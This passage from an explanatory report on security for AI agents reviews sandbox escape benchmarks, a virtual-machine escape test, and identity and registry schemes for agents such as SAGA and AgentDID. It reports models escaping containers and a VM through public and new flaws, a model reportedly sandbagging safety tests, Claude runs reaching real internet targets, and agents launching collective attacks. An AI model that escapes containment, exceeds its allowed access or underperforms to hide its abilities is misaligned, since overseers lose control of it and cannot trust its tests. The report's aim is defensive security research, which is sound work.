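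Researchers rarely combine these methods. Rashidi sorted 39 papers on execution security for coding agents into 17 categories. Five propose ways to isolate an agent, six propose permission systems, six present escape tests or other adversarial benchmarks, and only one, the Agent-Sentry paper, covers records of what agents did. None of the isolation or permission papers compares its system with one from the other group on a shared benchmark, so an owner can't learn from them whether a stronger sandbox or a stricter permission system would stop more of the same attacks.

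Rashidi also found that the papers proposing defences don't test them against the collections of real failures that other researchers have published. Every enforcement system in the review relies on the policy being written correctly. A conformance check won't detect a bad policy either, because a sandbox that matches the policy perfectly will still pass.

The review is a single-author preprint. Its documented checks confirm each paper's title, authors and main claim from the abstract page, which is a weak basis for statements about what the papers leave out. Still, its main observation fits the tests described below, which share little except the term "sandbox".

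### Fifty-one probes

Researchers who evaluate code from language models have to run it, so a harmful program could damage their test harness. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) uses 51 short Python programs to check whether such a harness is safe. Nineteen look for information about the system and its files, 17 concern changes to files and permissions, eight try to contact the outside world, and seven represent dangerous operations such as filling the disk or shutting down the machine.

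The team ran the probes on one installation of Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code as an ordinary user in a gVisor container and blocks nearly all network traffic. The sandbox stopped every attempt at outside communication and every dangerous operation. On a researcher's laptop without these protections, all the attempts at outside communication succeeded, and so did a forced shutdown.

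The probes also found, to the team's surprise, that code in the container on Dyff could read a list of settings that included keys and network addresses, so the team reviewed whether the container needed them. Probes are good at finding this kind of mistake because exposing it takes no clever attack, and it is easy to overlook in a long configuration file.

A total score out of 51 would mean little. Most programs in a container can read the time zone or processor type, which gives an attacker almost no help. Someone has to compare each result with what the container's work requires.

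"Denied" results can also mislead. To avoid damage, the team didn't carry out the riskier actions but, for example, checked whether the program had permission to change a file, and inferred from the blocked network that a flood of web requests would fail. Rabin and colleagues acknowledge that these substitutes don't guarantee that the real action would fail. They also recorded a result as denied if a probe didn't return the expected output, so a faulty probe could be mistaken for a working barrier. Running the same probe on an unprotected machine, where it should succeed, helps to rule this out.

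SandboxEval has other limits. It tested only one platform, and all its probes were written in Python for Linux. More importantly, each probe tries one thing and stops, whereas an agent can use the result of a failed attempt to choose the next one.

### A container inside a virtual machine

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well a model can escape a container sandbox. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's design and results.

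Each run takes place in a container inside a virtual machine. The team adds a weakness to the container's set-up or the virtual machine's kernel, and places a file with a secret phrase in the virtual machine, outside the container. The model can run any command in the container and has administrator rights there in most tasks. In the prompt, the team tells the model that it is in a container and must retrieve the phrase, but not which weakness they added. A run succeeds only if the model submits the exact phrase. If the model gets out of the container, the virtual machine should still separate it from the computer that runs the test.

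The 18 tasks cover three layers of software. Orchestration software manages groups of containers, and runtime software starts and runs each one.

| Layer | Tasks | Classes of weakness | Difficulty levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 4 | Excessive permissions, exposed internal services, unsafe handling of files or settings | One at level 2, two at 4, one at 5 |
| Runtime | 8 | Excessive privileges, exposed controls or host folders, flaws in container software | Three at level 1, one at 2, four at 3 |
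| Kernel | 6 | Poor separation of processes, missing permission checks, errors in memory handling | One at level 2, three at 3, two at 5 |

The levels estimate how long a security professional familiar with container escapes would need for a task. A level 1 task takes under ten minutes and a level 5 task takes one to two hours. One expert set the levels, and two others rated the tasks independently. Each pair of experts agreed on the level of only 9 to 11 of the 18 tasks, but they never differed by more than two levels.

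In the first round, the team tested nine models with five runs per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Each succeeded in 40% of its runs at level 3, and no model solved a task at level 4 or 5. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, every successful escape in this round used a weakness that was already public.

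The results on the easy tasks matter in practice because these tasks represent mistakes that developers make when they set up containers in a hurry. The strongest models exploited those mistakes easily. An industry survey that Rabin and colleagues cite found that 76% of containers in Docker, the most common container system, ran with elevated privileges, though not all of those would allow an escape.

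### The benchmark lasted two months

Within two months of publication, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models and raised the limit to 100 million tokens per run. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five runs, including the five tasks at levels 4 and 5.

Mythos Preview failed in 14 of its 90 runs, so its success rate per run was about 84%. The per-run rate can be much lower than the chance of succeeding at least once in several runs. A model with a 50% chance of success in each run has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97). An attacker who can retry needs only one success, so the higher figure is the relevant one for many purposes. The per-run rate matters more when a failed attempt would alert the owner.

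The table gives per-run results for the models the paper covers in most detail. The second-round success rates are calculated from the paper's counts of failed runs.

| Model | Token limit | Successful runs | Failed runs in which the sandbox broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% | None reported |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% | None reported |
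| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% | None reported |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% | None reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% | 14 of 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 67% | 19 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% | 20 of 31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% | 15 of 32 |

In all of Mythos Preview's failed runs, the model broke the sandbox while trying to escape, and the sandbox stopped responding. In the whole second round, 57 failed runs broke the container or the software around it, and 18 made the virtual machine unresponsive. Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures because a crash in a real system would attract attention and prevent the agent from doing anything more. This is reasonable for estimating how often an attack succeeds, but a crash isn't evidence that the boundary was strong. A system that automatically restarts broken containers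 might give the agent another attempt.

The paper gives two success rates for Claude Opus 4.5, 49% of runs in the first-round results and 56% of "samples", its word for runs, in the update. Marchand and colleagues don't explain the difference. The 56% may mean that Opus 4.5 solved 10 of the 18 tasks at least once, since the update compares it with Mythos Preview's 100%, which is the share of tasks solved at least once. If so, the change between the models is from 56% to 100% of tasks, or from 49% to 84% of runs. Either way, Mythos Preview had 40 times the token limit, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the model.

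Even a product name may not identify which version a team tested. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that Mythos Preview had two versions. The early one was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber abilities, and the one that selected users received in April was much stronger.

As of early October 2026, later models, such as GPT-6 Astra, appear to have no public scores on this benchmark. The public tasks would show little difference between models that solve all of them. AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations.

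### What the scores can't tell an owner

Every container in SandboxEscapeBench has a planted weakness, so the results measure only how often an agent finds and exploits a flaw that is there. An owner's risk is roughly that rate multiplied by the chance that the sandbox has a usable flaw. If one in fifty of a company's containers had such a flaw, and an agent could exploit it 84% of the time, the agent would escape from about 1.7% of the containers.

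The planted flaws are also public, and models may have learned about them in training. To separate finding a flaw from exploiting it, the team told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 what the flaw was. These hints helped both models when they had fewer than 100,000 tokens. With larger budgets, the hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. This experiment can't show how well either model would find an unknown flaw.

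#### Unintended solutions

Models reached the secret phrase in four ways that the designers hadn't planned. Two used default login details for the virtual machine, and two used a different kernel flaw from the intended one. The team changed the login settings, restricted the container or the kernel, and then read records of successful runs to look for other shortcuts.

A shortcut is a problem for a benchmark because success on a difficult task may reflect an easy mistake elsewhere. An escape by an unintended route is still as bad for the owner as one by the intended route. Configuration checks can also miss basic mistakes, since even specialists building a security test left default login details in place.

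#### Refusals and early exits

A model that refuses to attack a sandbox gets the same score as one that can't. GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 tasks in its first response, and about 46% of its runs contained language that resembled a refusal. In a sample of one run per task, GPT-5.2 gave up before using all its tokens in 92.3% of its failed runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 never gave up early.

GPT-5.2 scored 27%, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that newer training may have weakened the model's skills as an agent. But in their appendix they attribute a large share of the affected GPT models' failures to refusals, which would be a simpler explanation. Those refusals are not a reliable barrier, because in many of them the model asked for proof of authorisation before it would continue, and an attacker might get past that with a better prompt.

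A model could also hide what it can do. *AI Model Containment Failures Expose Cracks in Frontier Safety Testing* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in adversarial tests without being detected. A low escape score would be weak evidence that such a model cannot escape, unless testers also checked whether it had deliberately underperformed.

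#### Budgets, monitoring and motive

In the first round, each doubling of the token budget raised success by roughly the same amount. Marchand and colleagues warn that an agent that fails at one budget may still succeed at a larger one. Many first-round runs cost only about a dollar, so an attacker can retry cheaply.

The agents also had a simple harness with no lasting memory and no web search tool. Rashidi's review includes a study that compared five harnesses on 33 security challenges, using the same underlying model. No harness was consistently the best, and a system that combined them did better than any one alone. A SandboxEscapeBench score therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, and a determined attacker may have a better harness.

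Other conditions made escape easier than it would be in a well-run company. Nobody monitored the container, so the agent didn't need to avoid detection. The benchmark also tells the model to escape, so its results don't show how often an agent would try without that instruction. The wording of a prompt can affect behaviour considerably. In a study in Rashidi's review, the rate at which Claude Code took unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when researchers removed an explicit statement of what it was allowed to do. Those actions were harmless extra steps, not escapes, but a test with a carefully worded prompt could miss behaviour that appears in ordinary use.

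### Does a virtual machine hold?

Marchand and colleagues recommend that developers treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient, and the NCSC guidance they cite calls for at least a virtual machine. SandboxEscapeBench doesn't test whether an agent can escape from a virtual machine, although its own safety depends on agents being unable to do so.

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes a test of whether GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, could escape a virtual machine. Dinaburg, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, ran the test on his own Linux computer and planted no flaws. He told the agent that it was in a security competition and had to read a file outside the virtual machine.

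The test had three rounds. In the first, the agent found that the host's kernel had a recently disclosed flaw, wrote an attack for it and froze the whole computer. Dinaburg then updated the kernel. In the second round, the agent combined two flaws in the software that gives the virtual machine its network connection. Developers had already fixed both, but the fixes hadn't reached his version of Linux. He then rebuilt the virtual machine software from its latest source code with only the features he needed. In the third round, the agent escaped again through a chain of four flaws, three of them previously unknown. It worked for about 12 hours with little help except that Dinaburg restarted the computer when it froze.

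Dinaburg says the agent escaped three times, but his account supports only two. The first attack crashed the host before the agent could escape, although he believes more work would have fixed this. The test design also had weaknesses. Because he expected crashes, he started the agent on the host and let it log in to the virtual machine. This could have let it cheat, and he relied on being able to inspect the final attack. He had also turned off some of the processor's security protections, although the agent's attempt to exploit this was too unreliable to use.

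One tester's result on one computer can't establish how often agents escape, but it proves that a model available to selected testers in August 2026 could find new flaws and use them to leave a virtual machine. It's also evidence against TechRadar's claim that escapes are mainly due to poor configuration. Better settings would have made escape harder, but they couldn't have fixed flaws that nobody had reported.

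Sandboxes that emulate less hardware, such as Firecracker, might do better, but neither Dinaburg's test nor SandboxEscapeBench included Firecracker. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the AI company Perplexity runs each task on its agent platform in a Firecracker microVM.

Stronger models also make escape tests more dangerous to run. The outer virtual machine in SandboxEscapeBench had no known vulnerabilities when it was built, but that offers limited protection from a model that can find unknown ones. Running the benchmark with such a model would require a stronger outer boundary, such as a separate computer with no connection to other systems.

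### How much do clean runs prove?

Suppose an agent attempts to escape five times and fails each time. Its true chance of success might still be high. If *p* is the chance of escape in one run and the *n* runs are independent, the chance of no escapes at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For five clean runs, the upper bound on the escape rate is about 45%, because an agent that escapes in 45% of runs would still produce five clean runs in a row about one time in twenty.

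| Clean independent runs | 95% upper bound on the chance of escape per run |
|---|---|
| 5 | About 45% |
| 25 | About 11% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

The first-round scores of zero on SandboxEscapeBench's hardest tasks were therefore weak evidence that the models could not escape. Each model had five runs on each of the five tasks at levels 4 and 5. Twenty-five failures put a model's average chance of success across those tasks below about 11%, but its chance on any single task could have been as high as 45%.

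At a dollar a run, 299 runs of one task would cost about $300, which is affordable. But only genuine attempts count toward the bound. If an agent gave up early in 92% of the 299 runs, only about 24 full attempts would remain, and the bound would rise to about 12%. The result applies only to the model, harness, token limit and sandbox in the test. If the testers fix a flaw and test again, they have to restart the count.

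### From one agent to a fleet

A small chance of escape per run matters more when many agents run at once. If each run has a 0.1% chance of escape, 1,200 independent runs have about a 70% chance of at least one escape (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70).

A test that is reassuring for one agent can be almost worthless for a fleet. After 299 clean runs, the chance of escape might still be close to 1% per run, and at that rate a fleet making 1,200 runs would be virtually certain to have at least one escape. To keep the chance of any escape in those runs below 5%, the rate per run would have to be below about 0.004%. Testers would need about 70,000 clean runs to show this with 95% confidence.

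Very rare failures do occur across large numbers of test runs. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs, News Anyway reports, and InfoQ counts six in which Claude models reached the public internet and real targets, or roughly one in 23,500. This rate is only illustrative, because the runs had different tasks and network settings, and most may have had no open route to the internet.

The calculations above also assume that runs are independent. Agents in a fleet usually run the same model in copies of the same sandbox, so a flaw in that sandbox affects them all. Suppose that one sandbox version in a hundred has a flaw, and that an agent finds it in 10% of runs. The average chance of escape is again 0.1%. If all 1,200 agents use the same version, the expected number of escapes is still 1.2, but there is a 99% chance that none escapes and a 1% chance that about 120 do.

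Communication between agents can raise the risk further. One agent might find a way to write to a shared file and another might find a program that runs whatever the file contains, so together they could escape even if neither could alone. An agent that has a working method can also pass it to all the others. News Anyway reports that the researcher Eric Wallace described something similar at OpenAI, where agents that had learned to collaborate began to launch collective attacks.

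Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal this. If they can share discoveries, the whole fleet is the independent unit, so a clean test of 1,200 connected agents counts as one trial. Five such tests would give the same 45% upper bound as five clean runs of a single agent.

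## How can one agent verify another's identity?

Dana's assistant and the supplier's agent need a way to check each other's identity. A sandbox can limit what the assistant does to other machines, but it can't help the assistant decide whether a message really comes from the supplier's agent. The usefulness of an identity check depends on what the identity is tied to.

### What an identity can be tied to

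| Tied to | What a successful check shows | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| A key | The other party can use a particular private key | Who has a copy of the key, and everything about the agent |
| An owner | A known person or business registered the agent | The agent's software, model and instructions |
| A software version | A particular harness is running | The model, and any text in the context |
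| A model | A particular set of parameters produces the output | The agent's instructions, memory and tools |
| Current memory | The agent holds particular saved text | The next message it reads |

The items in the lower rows are better guides to how an agent will behave, but they also change more often. If the supplier's agent were identified by its current memory, it would become a different agent after every delivery, and Dana's assistant could never build up a record of dealing with it. Most systems therefore tie identity to a key and an owner, and treat the rest as claims that somebody has to check separately.

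*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identity of a model from that of a configured agent, a running process and a grant of authority. It finds that most identity-related weaknesses arise in the configured agent, because an attacker can alter its instructions, steal its credentials or misuse its tools without tampering with the model.

### A signed challenge

Suppose the supplier's agent has a private key *sk*, and Dana's assistant has the matching public key *pk*. The assistant's harness generates a random number *r* that it will never use again (a nonce) and sends it to the supplier's agent. Both sides also derive a value *c* from their encrypted connection. The supplier's agent returns

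*s* = Sign(*sk*, (*r*, *c*))

and the assistant continues only if Verify(*pk*, (*r*, *c*), *s*) accepts.

Someone who recorded an earlier exchange can't reuse the old signature, because it covers a different number. Including *c* prevents an impostor from succeeding by passing the number to the real supplier's agent and sending back its answer. The impostor has a separate connection to each agent, and the two connections have different values of *c*, so the check fails.

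A successful check shows that something with access to *sk* answered just now, over this connection. Like any signature, it can't rule out a stolen key or a prompt injection. Otsuka and colleagues describe how an attacker can take control of an agent mid-session while every check still passes.

The assistant must also already have the supplier's correct public key. Dana could ask the supplier for it in person, which is hard to fake and practical for a café with a few suppliers. For strangers, a third party has to vouch that a key belongs to the name attached to it.

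### Copies, moves and updates

If Dana copies her assistant's virtual machine, the original and the copy have the same notes and the same private key. Either can answer a challenge, and no cryptographic test can distinguish the original from the copy. They will soon differ because they receive different messages, but they will still appear to the supplier to be the same agent.

Dana might do this on purpose to handle more mail, but the supplier couldn't tell which copy had placed an order, and if an attacker got into one copy, Dana would have to replace the key for both. She could avoid these problems by giving each copy its own key and a statement from her that both act for her. Many organisations don't do this. In a 2026 survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities, and 45.6% used shared API keys for them.

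Special hardware can make a key harder to steal by storing it and never releasing it. But an attacker who controls the agent can still use the hardware to sign data. Otsuka and colleagues also warn that an owner can run the same protected software on several machines, so the hardware makes copying harder but doesn't prove that only one instance exists.

An agent should keep its name when it moves to another machine, even though its address changes. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides for this with two key pairs. The agent uses an operational key for everyday signatures, while whoever set up the agent keeps an administrative key that can change the published address or replace the operational key. Replacing the operational key during a move is sensible because the old machine may still contain a copy.

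Model updates are harder to handle. Huang and colleagues propose putting a hash of the model's parameters and software version in the identity record. A hash is a short value computed from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different one, so an updated model would no longer match its record. Dana couldn't use this by herself because her model runs on a provider's servers and she can't access its parameters.

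Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, object that the hash in this scheme is only a stored value that an outside issuer vouches for, so an agent could register one model and secretly run another. They propose comparing the agent's behaviour over time with its declared model. Otsuka and colleagues reject behaviour as a way to identify agents, because the same prompt can lead to quite different actions. Comparing many responses might well detect a swap for a much weaker model, but it would be far less likely to detect a model that misbehaves only when it reads a particular phrase.

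### Who vouches for an agent?

TLS is the standard protocol for encrypting web traffic. Normally only the website proves its identity, with a certificate from an organisation called a certificate authority. In mutual TLS, both ends present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys.

SPIFFE is a standard for naming running programs and giving them short-lived credentials. Its reference implementation, SPIRE, runs on each machine. Before issuing a credential, SPIRE compares properties of the requesting program, such as its user account and a hash of its container image, with a registered entry. A rogue program on the same machine therefore can't get another program's identity just by requesting it. Otsuka and colleagues report that the company Block uses SPIFFE for agents in production.

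A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its holder creates from a key pair without a central authority. Anyone can use the name to look up the public key in a shared register, often a blockchain. A DID reveals nothing else about the holder, so systems usually combine it with verifiable credentials, which are statements signed by an issuer. For example, a trade association might sign one confirming that an agent belongs to a registered wholesaler.

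With attestation, a processor measures software while loading it into a protected environment and signs the measurement. A remote verifier can compare this measurement with the expected one before releasing a secret or accepting an agent's work. Forough and colleagues point out that this helps only if the verifier knows what the measurement stands for. Dana would need to know which value belongs to a trustworthy version of the supplier's harness. The agent's memory store and tools may be outside the protected environment, in which case the measurement doesn't cover them.

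| Method | Who vouches | What it proves | What gets lost over several services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | A certificate authority | Each end of one connection holds the key for its certificate | The second service learns who the first service is, but not who called it |
| SPIFFE | The organisation that runs the machines | A registered program is running there | The original caller, unless the request carries separate proof |
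| DID with verifiable credentials | The holder for the name, and issuers for the claims | The holder controls the key, and the issuers signed the claims | Freshness, unless each service can send the original agent its own challenge |
| Attestation | The hardware manufacturer, and whoever publishes the expected measurement | Particular software loaded in genuine protected hardware | Evidence about every other environment in the chain |

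Suppose Dana's assistant sends an order to the supplier's agent, which forwards it to a warehouse. Mutual TLS shows the warehouse that the supplier's agent is calling, but the warehouse has to rely on that agent's claim that Dana's assistant placed the order.

AIMS, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), uses signed tokens that travel with the request. For each use, the agent signs the requested operation, the destination address, the time and a nonce, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the private key. The tokens can preserve the original caller's identity, but the recipient must still decide whether that caller had authority to make the request. Forough and colleagues list attestation evidence that covers a whole chain of agents as an open problem.

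All four methods verify what Otsuka and colleagues call the container of an identity, such as a key or a running program, but they do not show what the agent will do next.

### How SAGA controls who can contact an agent

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built SAGA, a system that combines identity checks with rules about contact and relies on a central registry called the Provider. Suppose both Dana and the supplier use it.

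To register the assistant, Dana proves to an outside identity service that she is a real person, then opens an account with the Provider. She creates the assistant's keys and signs a record of its name, device, network address and public keys. The Provider checks the record and signs it too. Because Dana's signature covers the network address, she has to sign a new record if the assistant moves to a new address.

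The supplier sets a contact policy that specifies which agents may contact its agent and how often they may ask for access. One rule might allow any calendar agent from a certain company ten one-time keys, and another might allow a named agent fifteen. If several rules match, the most specific one applies. The supplier can also block an agent.

The supplier has created a batch of one-time key pairs, signed the public keys and uploaded them. When Dana's assistant asks to contact the supplier's agent, the Provider checks the policy, gives the assistant one public key and reduces the assistant's remaining allowance by one. The assistant checks the supplier's signatures and connects directly to the supplier's agent over mutual TLS.

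**Access token.** The two agents now compute a shared secret using Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Let *o* be the secret half of the one-time key and *a* the assistant's long-term secret. The matching public values are *g*ᵒ and *g*ᵃ, where *g* is a public number and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The supplier's agent computes (*g*ᵃ)ᵒ, and the assistant computes (*g*ᵒ)ᵃ. Both get *g*ᵃᵒ, which an eavesdropper who knows only the public values can't feasibly compute.

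The supplier's agent uses this secret to encrypt an access token. The token contains a random number, the assistant's public key, a maximum number of requests, and issue and expiry times. The assistant attaches the token to each request, and the supplier's agent checks it without contacting the Provider. When the token expires or reaches its request limit, the assistant has to ask the Provider for another one-time key.

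The receiving agent issues the token, so the supplier controls access to its own agent. The supplier's agent must satisfy Dana's policy and get a separate token before it can start a conversation with Dana's assistant.

### SAGA's tests and costs

Syros and colleagues tested SAGA against eight malicious agents. SAGA rejected seven, including one that used another agent's token, one that the contact policy didn't allow and one that tried to register copies of itself. The eighth had a valid token, and SAGA let it in until the token expired.

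An attacker who took over the supplier's agent through prompt injection would be in the eighth group. SAGA would limit how long the attacker could misuse a token and how many requests they could make, but one request can be enough to plant a false memory.

The tests mainly confirm that the software follows its own rules. They also assume that attackers can't steal a benign user's login, break the encryption or deceive the service that verifies people. If an agent copies itself, the copy inherits the original's keys and can use its tokens. SAGA limits the copy to the original's permissions, and the two share each token's request limit because the receiving agent counts the requests.

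The team also claims that SAGA prevents an attacker from using many false identities, because every agent needs a unique registration. This claim is too strong, because unique names don't limit how many agents one person can register, and SAGA counts one-time keys separately for each agent. If a broad rule allows 25 keys per agent, ten agents with the same owner could get 250, or use up the supply meant for others.

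The running cost is small. If an agent sends *m* requests and each token allows *Q*, the total delay is

delay = (round trip to the Provider + cryptography) × ⌈*m*/*Q*⌉

where the last term is *m*/*Q* rounded up to a whole number. The cryptography took about 7 milliseconds. For 100 requests, a limit of ten per token means ten trips to the Provider, while a limit of one means a hundred. A higher limit saves time but lets an attacker who takes over an agent make more requests before the token runs out.

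With a limit of ten and the agents and the Provider on three continents, the team estimated that SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each task. The three tasks were arranging a meeting, filing expenses and writing a blog post. They took between 28 and 365 seconds, so the delay added less than 0.6% to each. The team based the network part of the estimate on existing measurements between distant locations, rather than on a worldwide trial.

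### What if the registry is malicious?

The original design trusts the Provider to follow the rules. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, dropped this assumption. Two of the three had also worked on SAGA. They carried out 16 attacks from a compromised Provider, which fall into six groups:

- keeping legitimate users out
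- registering users without checking that they are real people
- leaking passwords and email addresses
- ignoring owners' changes to their agents
- allowing forbidden contact
- blocking permitted contact

The fourth group is especially dangerous after a break-in. For example, Dana might tell the Provider to deactivate her assistant and receive a confirmation even though the Provider has done nothing.

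Laws and colleagues propose three main defences. The strongest, SAGA-BFT, keeps several copies of the registry, which must agree on every change. It needs 3*f* + 1 copies to tolerate *f* malicious ones, so tolerating one malicious copy takes four copies. In another design, the cloud operator compares the registry's traffic with its database. In the third, ordinary users send test requests whose correct answers they already know.

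| Defence | Share of SAGA's request capacity that remains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among copies (SAGA-BFT) | About 1% | Fails if too many copies are malicious |
| Monitoring by the operator | About 95% | Needs trustworthy records, and detects attacks only after they happen |
| Auditing by users | About 85% | Misses attacks that don't affect the auditors |

None of the three stops the Provider from leaking private data, because a component can follow every rule and still copy what it reads. The performance tests also replicated only the database. Laws and colleagues consider this representative because the database accounts for most of the overhead, but replicating the rest of the Provider would slow it down further.

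Losing 99% of capacity would be a serious problem for a registry that serves millions of agents, but a single user would notice it much less. In the team's example tasks, the Provider's part of the delay rose from 0.32 to 2.45 seconds, while the language model accounted for at least 8 seconds. A mixed design, which used SAGA-BFT for one of the registry's ten parts and monitoring for the rest, had an average delay of 0.63 seconds. An owner could reserve the stronger protection for agents that handle money or medical records.

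The figures for auditing depend on how the Provider chooses its victims. If it attacks a fraction *α* of requests at random, and auditors who recognise every attack make *m* checks every *δ* seconds, the expected time to detection is

*δ* / (1 − (1 − *α*)ᵐ)

Auditors making four checks every 15 seconds would take about 20 seconds to detect a Provider that attacks 30% of requests, and about an hour to detect one that attacks 0.1%. These results don't apply to a targeted attack, because the team's formula assumes that the Provider treats auditors like everyone else, and its simulated attacks struck all users indiscriminately. If a malicious Provider interferes only with Dana's assistant, auditors who test their own accounts may never see an attack.

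### Can an agent prove its current state?

Xu and colleagues built AgentDID, a system in which an agent's controller registers a decentralized identifier (DID) on a blockchain instead of in a central registry. Issuers sign credentials about the agent's model, tools, test results and compliance with regulations. To check the model, an issuer sends a new prompt and looks for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in the answer. The issuer does this when it grants the credential, so the check can't detect whether the agent later switches to a different model.

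When two agents meet, one sends a nonce and the other returns its credentials with a signature that covers the nonce. The first agent checks the signature, the nonce, the expiry dates and whether it trusts the issuers. It then runs a readiness probe by asking the other agent to do a small task, such as summarising some text, looking up the date and computing a hash within a time limit. It also runs a context check by asking for a signed hash of the conversation so far, which should match the first agent's own.

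Both tests can reveal ordinary faults. If the supplier's agent restarted and lost part of the conversation, including Dana's condition that delivery must be free, the hashes would differ. Dana's assistant could then repeat the condition before the supplier's agent booked anything.

An attacker who controls the other agent can pass both tests. A compromised agent has the real key and can sign any value, so Xu and colleagues are mistaken when they argue that a false hash would require a forged signature or two conversations with the same hash. The agent also has the conversation, so it can compute the correct hash and then act on secret instructions stored elsewhere. Including the agents' private notes in the hash would not fix this, because the hashes of two honest agents would then never match. The context check therefore shows only that the other agent can produce the expected hash, not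 that its memory is sound. An agent could also pass the probe by forwarding it to a more capable service and returning the answer.

The team ran between 1 and 50 pairs of agents at once. Each full check took about 13.5 seconds regardless of the number of pairs, and blockchain lookups took up nearly half of that time. The system completed 0.07 checks per second with one pair and 3.25 with 50, but the test involved far fewer agents than the millions that Xu and colleagues have in mind. A 13-second wait might be acceptable before a first order, but hardly before every message.

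### What the standards require

MCP connects agents to tools, and A2A connects agents to each other. Neither requires an agent to prove every claim in its description of itself.

According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the July release recommends that clients identify themselves on each request. The recommendation isn't binding, and a server can't rely on the name in a request unless it also authenticates the client. The release strengthens MCP's use of OAuth, and the Agentic AI Foundation expects many companies to connect it to the login systems they already have. However, *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, a post about the release candidate by the security vendor Tigera, notes that the specification still doesn't cover agent identity, delegation or audit.

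A2A calls an agent's published description its Agent Card. Under version 1.0, an agent *may* sign its card and clients *should* verify any signature, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*. An unsigned card is therefore valid. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the agent's name, description and skills among the required fields, but the field for the organisation that provides the agent is optional, so a valid card needn't name anyone responsible for the agent.

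To check a card's signature, the client first puts the card into a standard form so that differences in spacing don't matter. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation explains that the client then fetches the public key from a location named in the signature. An impostor could sign a false card and name a location that holds the impostor's own key. The signature would still pass the check, so the client also needs its own list of trusted signers, which A2A leaves to the operator. A card signed by a trusted signer may still contain false claims.

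The IETF texts are drafts, which their developers can still change or abandon. AIMS combines SPIFFE, signed request tokens and OAuth, and links each agent to an owner. When Otsuka and colleagues examined AIMS in April 2026, its security considerations section still read "TODO Security". *Agent-SD-JWT*, a draft from February 2026, would let an agent reveal selected parts of a signed card. A supplier's agent could then prove that it sells milk without publishing everything else it does.

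The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, one of its centres published a concept paper on authenticating and authorising agents and related problems. The AI Agent Standards Initiative began the same month and is meant to lead to standards that work across products. As of April, Otsuka and colleagues had found no NIST guidance that developers could implement.

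### Central registries and decentralised schemes

A central registry can require proof that each account belongs to a real person. This makes it harder for an attacker to create many false identities (a Sybil attack) and use them to inflate a reputation or get around limits on contact. The registry may still let each person register any number of agents, as SAGA does, and attackers can pay other people to open accounts.

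Anyone can create a DID. Xu and colleagues estimate the blockchain fee at 88 cents, so a thousand false identities would cost about $880. Dana's assistant could refuse to deal with agents that have no credential from an issuer it trusts. That would stop most false identities, but the issuer would then perform many of the functions of a central registry, and agents would have to trust it just as much.

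Otsuka and colleagues make the related criticism that decentralised schemes still depend on somebody to decide which issuers are acceptable and to maintain lists of withdrawn credentials. The advantage of these schemes over SAGA is that several organisations can share these roles, and an agent can keep its name if it stops using one of those organisations.

Neither approach protects privacy by default. SAGA's Provider can identify each agent's owner and sees whom the agent is trying to contact every time it needs a new one-time key. Tokens that allow more requests reveal less to the Provider, but they also help an attacker who has taken over an agent. With a DID, anyone who deals with the agent can compare records with others who have dealt with it. Using a separate DID for each relationship prevents this, but then the agent can't carry a good reputation from one customer to the next.

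Zero-knowledge proofs can hide part of this information because they show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An agent could prove that it belongs to a licensed wholesaler without giving the wholesaler's name. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an observer could still record when each check took place and who asked for it. Over thousands of checks, these records could reveal a company's suppliers and working hours.

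Strict identity rules also favour organisations that can afford to follow them. Otsuka and colleagues expect a two-tier system, in which large companies' agents carry well-managed credentials and agents from small businesses and hobbyists often fail the checks. A wholesaler with such rules might turn away Dana's honest assistant and accept a hijacked agent from a large chain.

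## How does authority pass from a person through a chain of agents?

After Dana's assistant confirms that a message comes from the supplier's agent, it still has to decide whether that agent may have what it requests. Suppose the agent requests Dana's appointments for next week so that the supplier can plan a delivery route. The request is authentic, but Dana has agreed to share only the times when she can receive a delivery. A stranger can get the café's opening hours without proving anything, because Dana gives them to everyone.

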